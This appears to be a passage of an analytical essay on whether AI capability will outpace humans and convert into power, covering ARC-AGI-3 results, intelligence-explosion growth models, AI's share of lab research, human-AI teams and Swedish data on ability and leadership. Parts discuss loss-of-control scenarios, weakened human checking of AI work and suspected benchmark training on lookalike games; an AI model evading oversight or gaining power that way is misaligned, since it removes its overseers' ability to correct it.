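Many other models still fail ARC-AGI-3. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October, scored 89% on the first ARC benchmark, a set of static puzzles, but 0.42% on this one. Because scores are capped at 100%, ARC-AGI-3 can no longer show whether the best models are improving.

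### Whether the games were really new

A high score shows fast learning only if the model hasn't already practised on similar games. Developers could have generated thousands of lookalikes and trained the model on those, even without access to the secret games.

The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model used the benchmark's code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. This time the foundation deliberately gave the secret games different mechanics from the public ones and made them harder.

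That may not have been enough. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public, and the model improved on its predecessor by much less on Witness, a private benchmark of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3, according to The Decoder. In one Witness puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older Opus 4.8. Guanghan Ning, who runs Witness, says this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though it can't show what data Anthropic used. The results are for Opus 5 and don't show whether Astra and later models have the same weakness.

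Even if all the companies trained on lookalikes, the skill would still be useful. People who have played many video games also learn new ones faster. But the models' quick learning might then be limited to the kinds of tasks they were prepared for, so it wouldn't be enough to establish a general ability to learn. ARC Prize itself doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world.

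### People and models on the same games

To study the learning process, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, asked people to think aloud while playing the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. They kept 144 successful runs by 64 people and compared them with public records of language models playing the same games, mostly with a *harness*, software around a model that helps it remember and plan.

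Models with harnesses needed fewer actions than people both to find the rules of a game and to use them. After a rule first took effect, people took 90.8 actions on average to show that they understood it, while the models took 24.4. After recognising all the main rules of a level, people needed another 95.1 actions to finish it, while the models needed 49.2.

People and models both relied on what they already knew. One person thought an object was a teleport pipe from the Mario games and dropped the idea when it didn't work, while a model compared another game to peg solitaire. People recognised 4% of the rules before seeing them take effect, and the models with harnesses recognised 7 to 11%. When looking for information, people just tried something to see what happened in about 41% of their actions, compared with about 11% for the models, whose exploration more often combined several purposes.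 People were also more likely to describe a rule loosely, for instance saying that an enemy follows the player, without working out its exact delay.

The gap of 90.8 to 24.4 probably exaggerates the models' lead, because Liu and colleagues told people to explain their thoughts in detail and not to worry about speed. People may also understand a rule well before they mention it, whereas models tend to write it out explicitly in their reasoning. A language model did most of the labelling, but the researchers checked 100 of its judgements about recognition and agreed with 97.

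The choice of games favours the models too. The foundation warns against using the public games to measure progress, because developers can build harnesses for them. In its early tests, one hand-made harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on one public game and left it at 0% on another. Liu and colleagues also kept only successful runs, which excludes people who gave up and models that failed. Their comparison supports the finding that good models can now learn such games in fewer actions than many people, but it doesn't reliably show how much better the models are.

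### Keeping what they have learned

Learning a game in a few hundred moves is less useful if the learner has to start again next time. Continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after deployment without losing earlier skills, would let such gains build up. Olin-Ammentorp describes AI systems' long-term learning as limited. People form short-term memories in seconds, consolidate what they know over hours of sleep and build skills over months. A deployed model normally relies on its fixed weights, its context and any notes it can access.

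Developers could keep training the weights, but the network may then forget what it learned earlier. Imagine a network with a single weight. It does the first task best when the weight is 2, and the second when it is 5. If it learns the second task after the first, the weight moves to 5 and the network loses the first skill. Training on both together leaves the weight around 3.5, which suits neither. A real network has billions of weights and can often find values that suit both tasks, but only if training on the new task doesn't overwrite what it learned from the old one.

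One remedy is to keep old examples and mix them with the new ones. Digital systems can do this well because, as Genewein and colleagues note, they can store experience and replay it any number of times. The remedy takes more computation as the stock of old examples grows. If a developer mixes in nine old examples for every new one, training takes ten times as many steps as it would on the new material alone.

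Another approach lets some of a model's weights change while it runs. Irie and Gershman review networks in which one part, with fixed weights, keeps rewriting the weights of another part as new input arrives. The changing weights act as a short-term memory that, unlike a transformer's, doesn't have to grow with every word. Learning from a long text therefore takes less computation, but the method doesn't by itself give the model skills that last for years.

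Astra's scores show how much a system can gain from better memory within a task, without any change to its weights. In the Standard set-up, Astra developed its own shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. These notes lasted for one game. To carry a skill from one task to the next, a system needs either notes it can find and apply later, or new training.

Retraining may be good enough for a company with many copies of a system. Suppose 10,000 copies of the tax office's system each work out something useful in a month, and the supplier trains a new version on their records at the end. Until then, one copy might solve the same problem 20 times because it forgets the answer after each case, whereas an inspector would remember it after the first. But every copy of the new version can have the answer at once, while the inspector has to teach her colleagues.

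## Whether faster learning makes the gap grow

If a machine learns ten times as fast as a person and both start the same subject on the same day, then after t days the machine has had the equivalent of 10t days of the person's study. Its lead over the person depends on how much there is still to gain from studying.

In a finite subject, like the tax office's new form, the person eventually catches up. In many other subjects people keep improving, but more and more slowly. Suppose each doubling of study adds one grade of skill. The machine's lead is then

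log₂(10t) − log₂(t) = log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 grades,

which is the same after a week as after ten years. The lead keeps growing only if the returns to study fall off more slowly than this. If every day of study adds the same amount, for example, the machine is 9t days' worth of skill ahead after t days.

A difference in speed is not enough to make the gap between two learners grow forever. *The Trap of Presumed Equivalence* (Dolgikh, 2024) describes a scenario in which artificial intelligence progresses faster than natural intelligence, and the two diverge more and more in their abilities, resources and values. For that to happen, either there must always be more to gain from studying the subject, or the machine must keep learning faster.

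Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets about 1.5 times better for its price, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. Together, these changes are equivalent to multiplying developers' computing power by more than ten each year. If each doubling of computing power adds one grade of skill, AI systems would gain about 3.3 grades a year, while people whose brains stay the same would gain almost nothing from the extra computing. The gap between AI systems and unaided people would then grow steadily, despite diminishing returns, for as long as computing power keeps growing at this rate.

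### Research that speeds itself up

Companies may run out of money or electricity for more computers. Good's intelligence explosion doesn't need them, because better machines would design better machines still. Economists have a standard model of research that helps to test this idea, which Charles Jones published in 1995. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI:

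dA/dt = L^λ × A^(1−β).

A is algorithmic efficiency. If A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system to the same level. dA/dt is how fast A is rising, and L is the amount of research effort. λ (lambda) is the return to effort. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If it is lower, progress speeds up by less than that because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β (beta) measures how quickly research gets harder as researchers use up the easy ideas.

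Dividing by A gives the growth rate, L^λ × A^(−β). With a fixed number of human researchers, growth slows as A rises. But suppose AI does all the research, and a doubling of efficiency lets the same computers do twice as much of it. L is then proportional to A, and the growth rate varies as

A^(λ−β).

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β, stays at the same rate if they are equal, and slows down if β is greater. Suppose that λ is 1 and that A doubles in the first year. These are the results for three values of β, along with the lead over a rival who follows exactly the same path a year later:

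| β | A after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Lead over the rival after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 5.8 | 68 | 12 times |
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 times |
| 1.5 | 2 | 3.3 | 5.0 | 1.5 times |

A rises in every row, so AI keeps moving further ahead of people who don't improve, even when the condition isn't met. The condition affects how fast that gap grows and whether a small lead over another AI project becomes a large one. When β is 1.5, the leader's advantage over its rival shrinks from 2 times after one year to 1.5 times after three.

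*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a feedback loop that weakens. The first digital researchers make the next generation perform twice as well, that generation makes its successor perform only 1.5 times as well, and so on. AI would keep improving itself, but the improvement would slow from the start. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find quickly enough, whereas Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines.

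When β is 0.5, A becomes infinite after about 41 months. That can't happen, so something has to slow progress before then. Genewein and colleagues expect growth of this kind to follow an S-shaped curve, but nobody knows how far above human ability it would start to slow.

### Whether the condition holds

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of the ratio of λ to β, called the returns to research. Their central values range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research, and any value above 1 meets the condition. If returns stayed that high and nothing else slowed progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation. The paper's many co-authors include Hinton and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

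These estimates come from the history of human research, and they describe what would follow once AI does everything. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, when AI does only part of the work. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Progress sustains itself if

returns to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points gained from efficiency > 1.

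They take the returns to be about 1. The last factor is about 6.5, the number of points a model gains when efficiency rises 2.7-fold. The middle factor therefore has to be at least 1/6.5, which means that a new model scoring one point higher than the last would have to make its developer's research at least about 15% more productive.

To see how near this is, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early studies found no clear benefit to programmers from AI. More recently, Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is

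4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09,

or 9% a point. It would have taken a gain of about nine times to reach 15%. Cunningham and colleagues also think four times is very likely too high, and the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI systems, found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times when it surveyed technical workers. They conclude that progress isn't yet sustaining itself, although the gain per point seems to be increasing.

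The conclusion depends a lot on how fast algorithms are improving, which outsiders can't measure well. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, so they put the returns at 1. They also list an estimate by Ho that efficiency grows tenfold a year. By the same formula, that would raise the returns to about 2.1 and lower the threshold to 7%, which the 9% already exceeds. If efficiency grows only 2.5-fold a year, another estimate they list, the threshold would be 18%.

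### More AI researchers or better ones

The model adds up research effort as if enough weak researchers could always replace a strong one. On this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models, and enough copies of a mediocre AI system could replace a brilliant one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) tries to fix this flaw.

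Tadepalli splits research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. AI can then improve in two ways. It can do more of the tasks, which he calls capability, or do more work with the same computers on the tasks it can already do, which he calls efficiency. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, even unlimited computing power can't raise research output by more than a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)),

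where σ (sigma) measures how easily progress on one task makes up for a lack of progress on another. With his value for σ, 0.61, the limit is about 6 when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 when it can do 90%. Copying AI researchers therefore does little good beyond a certain point unless they also learn to do new tasks. New skills aren't enough either, because the same computers would have to spread their work over more tasks.

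An intelligence explosion requires the returns on both capability and efficiency to exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he randomly varied all the uncertain inputs, an explosion followed in 49% of cases. The share was 0% in the fifth of cases with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% in the fifth with the fastest. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse had also estimated a roughly even chance of accelerating progress from software alone.

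The 49% figure mostly reflects how little anyone knows about the inputs. It also leaves out some obstacles, because Tadepalli counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not what they need for experiments and for training new models. Chan and colleagues think the evidence on experiments is mixed. If researchers have to test ideas on larger models as the best models grow, the limited data suggest that better software can't cause an explosion by itself. It might if small tests remain a good guide to what works in large models.

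Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues say a training run can last three months or more. If every new generation needed a fresh run that long, there could be at most four generations a year, however clever the researchers were. Developers can avoid some of the wait by improving an existing model, but nobody has shown how far that can go.

Progress could also speed up in some abilities and not in others. Suppose training has two steps that each use half the computing power, and AI makes one of them need a thousand times less. The total computing power needed falls only by about half, and further progress depends on the other step. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of limited burst a growth spurt. They think AI is more likely to accelerate first in tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. Self-sustaining progress in those tasks might not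 make AI any better at judging which minister will keep a promise. The intelligence gap would then grow quickly in the skills that improve AI, but perhaps slowly in those that win power.

### How much research AI does now

Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, based on ratings of the work by Anthropic's own models.

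Neither figure measures how fast research is going. If the 26% had once taken people 26% of their time and now took no time at all, the whole would go only

1 / 0.74 ≈ 1.35

times as fast. The real gain could be higher because AI also helps with the other 74%, or lower because people have to explain and check the work they hand over. Lines of code are an even worse measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the number merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but a longer program isn't necessarily a better one.

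Tests of judgement are better evidence of whether AI could run research by itself. Anthropic compared its researchers' decisions about what to do next with Claude's. Its Mythos Preview model did better than the researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. An automated system has also written a paper that passed peer review for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the conference. However, Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

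OpenAI has said that the share of its research computing used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. That shows how useful its staff find AI, but it also means that research inputs may have been growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed. If progress doesn't speed up after such an increase, the returns to research must be lower than they look.

### How long a task AI can finish

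METR's *time horizon* is the most common measure of progress towards automated research. METR measures how long skilled people take to complete a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds in half its attempts. Tadepalli reports that the horizon of the best systems has doubled every four to seven months.

A month of full-time work is about 20 times as long as a day's work, so going from day-long tasks to month-long ones would take 4.3 doublings. That would be about a year and a half if each doubling takes four months, and two and a half years if each takes seven. Chan and colleagues similarly say that some tentative extrapolations have AI completing several-month research projects by mid-2028.

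The trend is probably the best evidence that the gap is growing in any one kind of work, but it's hard to say how large the gap is now. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks, and the best systems had already reached that limit. A system that fails half the time may also be of little use for work where mistakes have serious consequences. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that research benchmarks set well-defined tasks with quick feedback, while human researchers must choose what to work on, coordinate with other teams and often wait days for a result.

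Doubling the horizon doesn't double the share of research that AI can do. Tadepalli assumes that long tasks follow a Pareto distribution, in which each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks still out of reach. If that fraction is a quarter and AI can't yet do 40% of the tasks, the share it can't do falls to 30% after one doubling, 22.5% after two and about 17% after three. The horizon is then eight times as long, but the share of tasks that AI can do has risen only from 60% to about 83%. Some tasks always remain out of reach under this assumption, so Tadepalli asks how fast automation is proceeding instead of when it will be complete.

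### When tests take time

AI research suits machines because they can test many ideas on a computer, whereas a chemist has to make a compound to find out what it does. Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer, built a model of how much intelligence helps when each test takes a fixed time (Luuk (2026), *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*).

In the model, a researcher faces a pool of hypotheses, and a fraction p of them are productive. Intelligence is the *selection rate* s, the chance that the researcher picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise the researcher picks at random and may still be lucky. The chance that the next test is productive is therefore

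s + (1 − s) × p.

Compare a very able researcher, with a selection rate of 0.9, and an ordinary one, with a rate of 0.1, when a tenth of the hypotheses are productive. The able one succeeds with a chance of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 and the ordinary one with a chance of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The able one is

0.91 / 0.19 ≈ 4.8

times as fast. If each test takes a month, they wait on average 1.1 months and 5.3 months for a useful result. If only one hypothesis in a hundred is productive, the speed-up rises to 8.3, because lucky guesses are rarer. However hard the problem gets, it can't exceed 0.9/0.1 = 9.

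Luuk then simulated searches in which some discoveries open the way to others, and in some of them ten important tests also needed authorisation. A fast test took one unit of time and a slow one took 100. Authorisation made a fast test take 20 times as long and a slow one five times as long. These are the average times until each researcher had made all the discoveries within reach:

| Setting | Selection rate 0.9 | Selection rate 0.1 | Speed-up |
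|---|---|---|---|
| Fast tests | 10.5 | 90.3 | 8.6 |
| Fast tests, ten authorisations | 51.5 | 146 | 2.8 |
| Slow tests | 979 | 8,753 | 8.9 |
| Slow tests, ten authorisations | 1,846 | 10,093 | 5.5 |

Slow tests hardly changed the ratio, but they made everybody take about a hundred times as long. If one unit of time is a day, the more able researcher finishes 80 days ahead with fast tests and 21 years ahead with slow ones. So slow tests would give people more time to react to a more capable rival, but could also leave them behind for longer.

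Luuk concludes that authorisations disproportionately slow down the most capable systems, which is true in relative terms. With fast tests, the authorisations made the able researcher take almost five times as long and the ordinary one only 1.6 times as long, because a similar delay is a larger share of a shorter project. But the ordinary researcher lost more time, 56 units compared with 41. The comparison also assumes that both have to ask permission, and a system that broke the rules would avoid the whole 41-unit delay.

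The simulation contains a limited number of discoveries, so all the researchers ended up with roughly the same ones. The gap opened and then closed, as it does with the tax form. In a field that never runs out of discoveries, the able researcher would keep making several times as many, and the gap would keep growing.

### How far the limit follows from the definition

The limit of 9 comes from the selection rates that Luuk chose. A selection rate is a probability, so nobody can score above 1, and the best possible researcher can be at most ten times as fast as one who scores 0.1. Luuk also tried a selection rate of 0.0009, which raises the limit to 1,000, and found speed-ups of 77 and 82 without authorisations. He has no measurement showing that human scientists score 0.1, so the model can't show that a superintelligence would be at most nine or ten times as fast as them.

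The definition also leaves out designing better tests, which is one of the main things good scientists do. Suppose one of 1,024 samples is contaminated. A researcher who tests them one at a time needs about 512 tests on average. A researcher who mixes half of them together and tests the mixture can rule out 512 samples at once, and one who keeps halving the remainder this way finds the contaminated sample in ten tests. The second researcher is about 50 times as fast, although each test takes just as long.

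Luuk accepts that the simulation leaves out better instruments, which could make later tests much faster, but he argues that somebody has to spend time developing and checking them first. He also thinks richer tests would add little, because his best researcher already wastes almost no tests. The contaminated sample shows that this needn't be true. How often real problems allow such shortcuts is an empirical question, and the answer surely differs between fields.

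Luuk's point that some tests can't be hurried is the part of his argument that doesn't depend on his definition. A drug trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but didn't detect it until 2012, after they had built a machine capable of detecting it.

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this and still think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is more likely than not. They expect AI to reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations and choose the rest with great care. Mathematics and computer science could also advance quickly even if medicine and particle physics stood still, so average progress doesn't have to wait for the slowest field. This is a good argument about overall progress, but it is weaker for a particular route to power that needs, say, an untested new weapon.

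### Whether people with AI keep pace

The comparisons so far are between AI and people who work without it, but people can also use AI to keep up. The best evidence on how well that works is Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone's meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to beat both when the person was better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better.

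It's easy to see how a person can make a better system worse. Suppose an AI system classifies 90% of tax returns correctly and an inspector classifies 70% correctly. If she overrules it on a tenth of the returns without knowing which ones it has got wrong, together they get

0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 70% = 88%

right. She helps only if she can tell when to overrule it, and that probably gets harder as the system improves. The experiments date from 2020 to 2023, so the AI systems in them were much weaker than today's. People did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing, than in tasks that involved making a decision.

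People can also learn from a machine and then do better without it. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Minkyu Shin and colleagues later used a strong Go program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The professionals played better after such programs appeared, and more often tried moves that nobody had played before. The programs are still far stronger, but the players improved by learning from them. A comparison of how fast people and machines learn separately leaves out this gain. Go suits this kind of learning because a player can try a move against the program and see at once what is wrong with it.

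In many jobs, people also have to read and approve what AI produces. Let h be the share of the original working time that people still have to spend, and let m be how many times faster AI does the rest. The whole job is then

1 / (h + (1 − h)/m)

times as fast as before. If people still have to do a fifth of the work, a system that is ten times as fast makes the team 3.6 times as fast. A system that is 100 times as fast makes it 4.8 times as fast, and no system can make it more than five times as fast. The team keeps getting faster, but it falls further and further behind the AI working alone.

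A company can raise the limit by checking less. If engineers merge eight times as many lines of code and read them all as carefully as before, they spend eight times as long reading. To avoid this, they can read faster, check only a sample or let another AI system do the checking. Chan and colleagues warn that people who take less part in AI research could miss problems, and they report that recent systems have become harder to oversee. Measures of speed don't capture the risk of checking less, at least until something goes wrong.

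Most organisations are nowhere near this limit. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years, partly because firms take time to reorganise their work. A firm that has barely started to use AI has a lot of room to catch up, so the gap between people with AI and AI alone may at first depend more on how people use AI than on what those people are capable of.

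Governments are less free to speed up than firms. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to an ordinary century in which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, thought they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours. AI advisers could have given the president better options in those hours, but he would still have needed time to read them, argue about them and hear back from Moscow.

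## Cognitive ability and power among individuals

A growing gap leads to a loss of control only if ability brings power. People are one source of evidence, since they differ widely in both reasoning ability and power. Patel guessed that extreme power correlates with intelligence even less than with height. Sweden has good data for checking this, because its military tested nearly all men at about age 18 for decades, and researchers can link their scores to their later jobs.

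### Swedish conscripts who went on to run things

*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) uses the records of 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. As conscripts, the men had taken a written test of reasoning, vocabulary, spatial ability and technical understanding. Psychologists had also interviewed them and rated their noncognitive ability, which included persistence, emotional stability and willingness to take responsibility.

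The median chief executive of a large company (one with assets above about $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83% of men on the written test and 92% in the interview, and was taller than 74%. The 83rd percentile is an IQ of about 114 on the usual scale, which has an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Patel's guess therefore looks wrong for Swedish chief executives, but not by much. Adams and colleagues estimate that noncognitive ability has a weight of 58% in who becomes a chief executive, cognitive ability 31% and height 12%. They also estimate that an extra centimetre of height counts as much as about 0.9 of an IQ point.

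More than 60,000 men in the sample had a better combination of the three traits than the median head of a large company. Around 18,000 of them worked in management, over 100 times the number of heads of large companies. Most of these men would have missed out however companies chose, because there were so few posts. Half of the posts went to men outside the top 5% on the combined traits, which is better evidence that companies choose on other grounds. Ability also counted for less in family firms. The founders and heirs who ran them scored about half a standard deviation lower on the written test than the heads of other companies.

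Among chief executives, the three traits together explain about 7% of the variation in company size and 9% of the variation in pay. These figures understate how much ability matters for becoming a chief executive, because they leave out everyone who didn't become one. Similarly, height helps people become professional basketball players but is a poor guide to which professionals score most.

The results for politicians are similar. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) matched the military's test scores to everyone who stood for a Swedish municipal council or the national parliament between 1982 and 2010. Male mayors scored 0.68 standard deviations above the average man on the written test, and male members of parliament scored 0.84 above, equivalent to IQs of about 110 and 113. Candidates who lost scored lower than those who won.

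In Sweden, politicians' cognitive ability is mostly not a by-product of coming from privileged or well-connected families. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their siblings and found that the politicians' lead in cognitive score was 70% as large as their lead over the general population. The politicians' fathers also had incomes close to those of the population as a whole, whereas doctors and the heads of large companies came disproportionately from well-off homes.

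But the people who govern aren't the most able. Doctors had the highest cognitive scores of the groups Dal Bó and colleagues compared, and lawyers and academic social scientists also outscored mayors. Scores among politicians don't quite follow power either. Members of parliament score higher than mayors, yet Swedes commonly see a mayor as more influential than an ordinary member of parliament, since municipalities spend about a quarter of the country's GDP.

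These results come from men in one stable democracy with little corruption. Ability probably matters less where a ruler gives offices to relatives.

### What a correlation of 0.25 means

In *Intelligence and leadership* (2004), Timothy Judge, Amy Colbert and Remus Ilies combined 151 samples from many kinds of group and found a correlation of 0.21 between intelligence and leadership. People in such studies tend to vary less in intelligence than people in general, and correcting for this raised the correlation to 0.27. Leadership correlated more strongly with how intelligent someone seemed than with their score on a written test. Seeming clever may help people become leaders, or people may assume their leaders are clever.

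Suppose that the correlation r between ability and power is 0.25. If both follow the usual bell curve, the best estimate of a person's power is

expected power = r × ability,

with both measured in standard deviations from the average. Someone two standard deviations above average in ability (an IQ of 130, which about one person in 44 reaches) should on average stand 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 standard deviations above average in power. That puts them ahead of about 69% of people.

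Ability then accounts for r², or about 6%, of the variation in power. The other 94% reflects other traits, family, luck and errors in measuring ability and power. In the Swedish studies, noncognitive ability matters at least as much as cognitive ability, and a family company can pass to a son who would not have been chosen to run it in open competition. Nobody has a good measure of luck, such as happening to work for a manager who is about to be promoted.

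A weak correlation can still matter a lot at the extremes. If the correlation between IQ and power is 0.25, a person with an IQ of 130 has only about a 3% chance of being among the most powerful 1% of people, but that is almost four times the 0.8% chance of a person of average ability.

The same formula also predicts ability from power. People in the top 0.1% for power are at least 3.1 standard deviations above average, so the least powerful of them should average about 0.25 × 3.1 ≈ 0.8 standard deviations above the mean in ability. The members of parliament were at 0.84, and the median head of a large company, who is in the top 0.1% for income, was at about 0.95. If ability helps a little and many other things help too, one would therefore expect people at the top to be moderately clever, even if voters and shareholders don't dislike very clever people.

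### Leaders who are too clever to follow

Some psychologists think that a leader can be too clever. In 1985 Dean Keith Simonton proposed a model in which intelligence has two opposing effects on a person's influence within a group. A more intelligent member can outthink more people in the group, and so could help more of them, but fewer people can understand what that member proposes.

A simplified version shows why this produces a peak. Suppose that a member's influence is

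(share of the group who are less able) × (share of the group who can follow them),

and that people can follow anyone up to 2.4 standard deviations above themselves, a figure chosen to put the peak where Simonton put it. A member of average ability is abler than 50% of the group and 99% can follow them, so their influence is 0.50. At 1.2 standard deviations above average, both shares are 88% and influence is at its highest, 0.78. At three standard deviations the member is abler than nearly everyone, but only 27% can follow, and influence drops to 0.27. In a group with an average IQ of 100, the best IQ for a leader would be about 118.

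John Antonakis, Robert House and Simonton tested this in 2017 on 379 managers in 30 countries. The managers took an intelligence test, and about eight colleagues rated each one's leadership. Ratings rose with IQ up to about 120 and then fell, roughly as the model predicts.

The researchers measured how colleagues saw the managers' behaviour but had no data on what the managers' teams achieved. A manager whom colleagues find hard to follow may still make better decisions. The ratings do matter for power, because a leader needs willing followers. But if being too clever seriously harmed a career, it should also reduce pay. Adams and colleagues checked for this by splitting the ablest conscripts into bands of about 1% of the population each, and found that chief executives' pay kept rising with ability in a nearly straight line.

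The model also assumes that leaders can't make themselves easier to understand. Many very able people find this hard, but it is a skill they can learn. A good barrister, for example, can explain a complicated fraud to jurors who could not have worked it out themselves.

### The highest earners

Researchers disagree more about whether ability keeps rising with income among top earners. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) studied 59,000 Swedish men who had taken the conscription test. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them. A University of Amsterdam press release (2023) quotes the suggestion that luck and the social environment a person was born into probably play a major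 role at this level.

Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö then studied more than 350,000 men in each of Finland and Norway and found the reverse. According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024), average ability rises most steeply among the highest earners. Some men with high scores earned very little, but men with the lowest scores were almost absent among the top earners. In Terviö's earlier work on the Finnish data, *Notes on the shape of the ability earnings relation*, the steepening appears both in average earnings at each level of ability and in average ability at each level of earnings.

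The top 1% of the Swedish sample contains only about 590 men, against at least 3,500 in each of the other two samples, so the Swedish result is more affected by chance. The countries may also really differ. Either way, the Swedish plateau is not enough to support a general claim that ability stops mattering near the top.

Wages also leave out income from owning assets, which is closer to economic power. Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström (2023) found in *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* that cognitive ability in Sweden predicts income from capital much better than it predicts earnings from work. A study of salaries alone may therefore miss part of what ability brings. Income is still only a rough measure of power, since a surgeon may earn more than the minister who decides whether her hospital stays open.

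### Individuals and nations

Patel cites Garett Jones for the view that cognitive skill matters far more for nations than for individuals. In *Hive Mind* (2015), Jones estimates that an extra IQ point is associated with about 1% higher wages for a person, while an extra point in a country's average IQ is associated with about 6% higher output per head. A 15-point difference would then correspond to 1.01¹⁵ ≈ 1.16 times the wages for a person and 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 2.4 times the output per head for a country. Jones attributes the larger national effect to people benefiting from the skills of those around them. Skilled populations save more, cooperate more and choose better policies, and a worker gets more done when her colleagues make fewer mistakes.

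The national figures are much less reliable than the individual ones. Many come from a dataset by the psychologist Richard Lynn and the political scientist Tatu Vanhanen. The first version, published in 2002, gave average IQs for 185 countries but had test results for only 81. Lynn and Vanhanen estimated the rest from neighbouring countries, and some of their samples were small or unrepresentative. They put the average for much of sub-Saharan Africa below 70. Jelte Wicherts and colleagues reviewed the African studies in 2010, estimated an average of about 80, and doubted that the tests measured the same ability there as in Europe.

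International school tests are a better source. Eric Hanushek and Ludger Woessmann found that among 50 countries, those whose pupils scored one standard deviation higher grew about two percentage points a year faster between 1960 and 2000. This suggests that Jones's pattern doesn't depend entirely on bad data, but it doesn't show that higher scores cause faster growth, since good government could improve both. Average IQ scores rose by around three points a decade in many countries during the twentieth century, much too fast for genetic change to explain.

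If Jones is right, studies of individuals could underestimate what a large population of capable AI systems would achieve together, since such a population is more like a nation than a person. But in his explanation, much of the benefit of a person's ability goes to other people. A skilled population makes its members rich without giving the most skilled control over the rest. AI systems could likewise produce great wealth for a society and have little say in how it is run.

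### Beyond the human range

The evidence on individuals does refute a strong version of the claim that ability brings power, in which the cleverest person in a group usually ends up in charge. It says much less about machines that are far more capable than anyone, for a statistical reason. A correlation depends on how much each factor varies in the group under study. Suppose that

power = 0.25 × ability + everything else,

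and that among people this gives a correlation of 0.25. Now imagine a population in which ability varies ten times as much, while everything else varies as before and each unit of ability still adds the same amount of power. The correlation would be 0.93, and ability would account for about 87% of the variation in power instead of 6%. Weight predicts little about who wins within one boxing division, but it would decide most fights if flyweights had to face heavyweights.

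This doesn't show that ability would dominate, because nobody knows whether each extra unit of ability would keep adding the same amount of power. If the straight line continued, a system 20 standard deviations above the human average in ability would be five standard deviations above average in power, a level that about 2,300 of the world's eight billion people would exceed. In the simplified version of Simonton's model, the system would have no influence at all, because nobody could follow it. Both predictions could be far too low if ability let the system find ways to gain power that no person has thought of. Studies of conscripts and managers can't show which of these possibilities is right.

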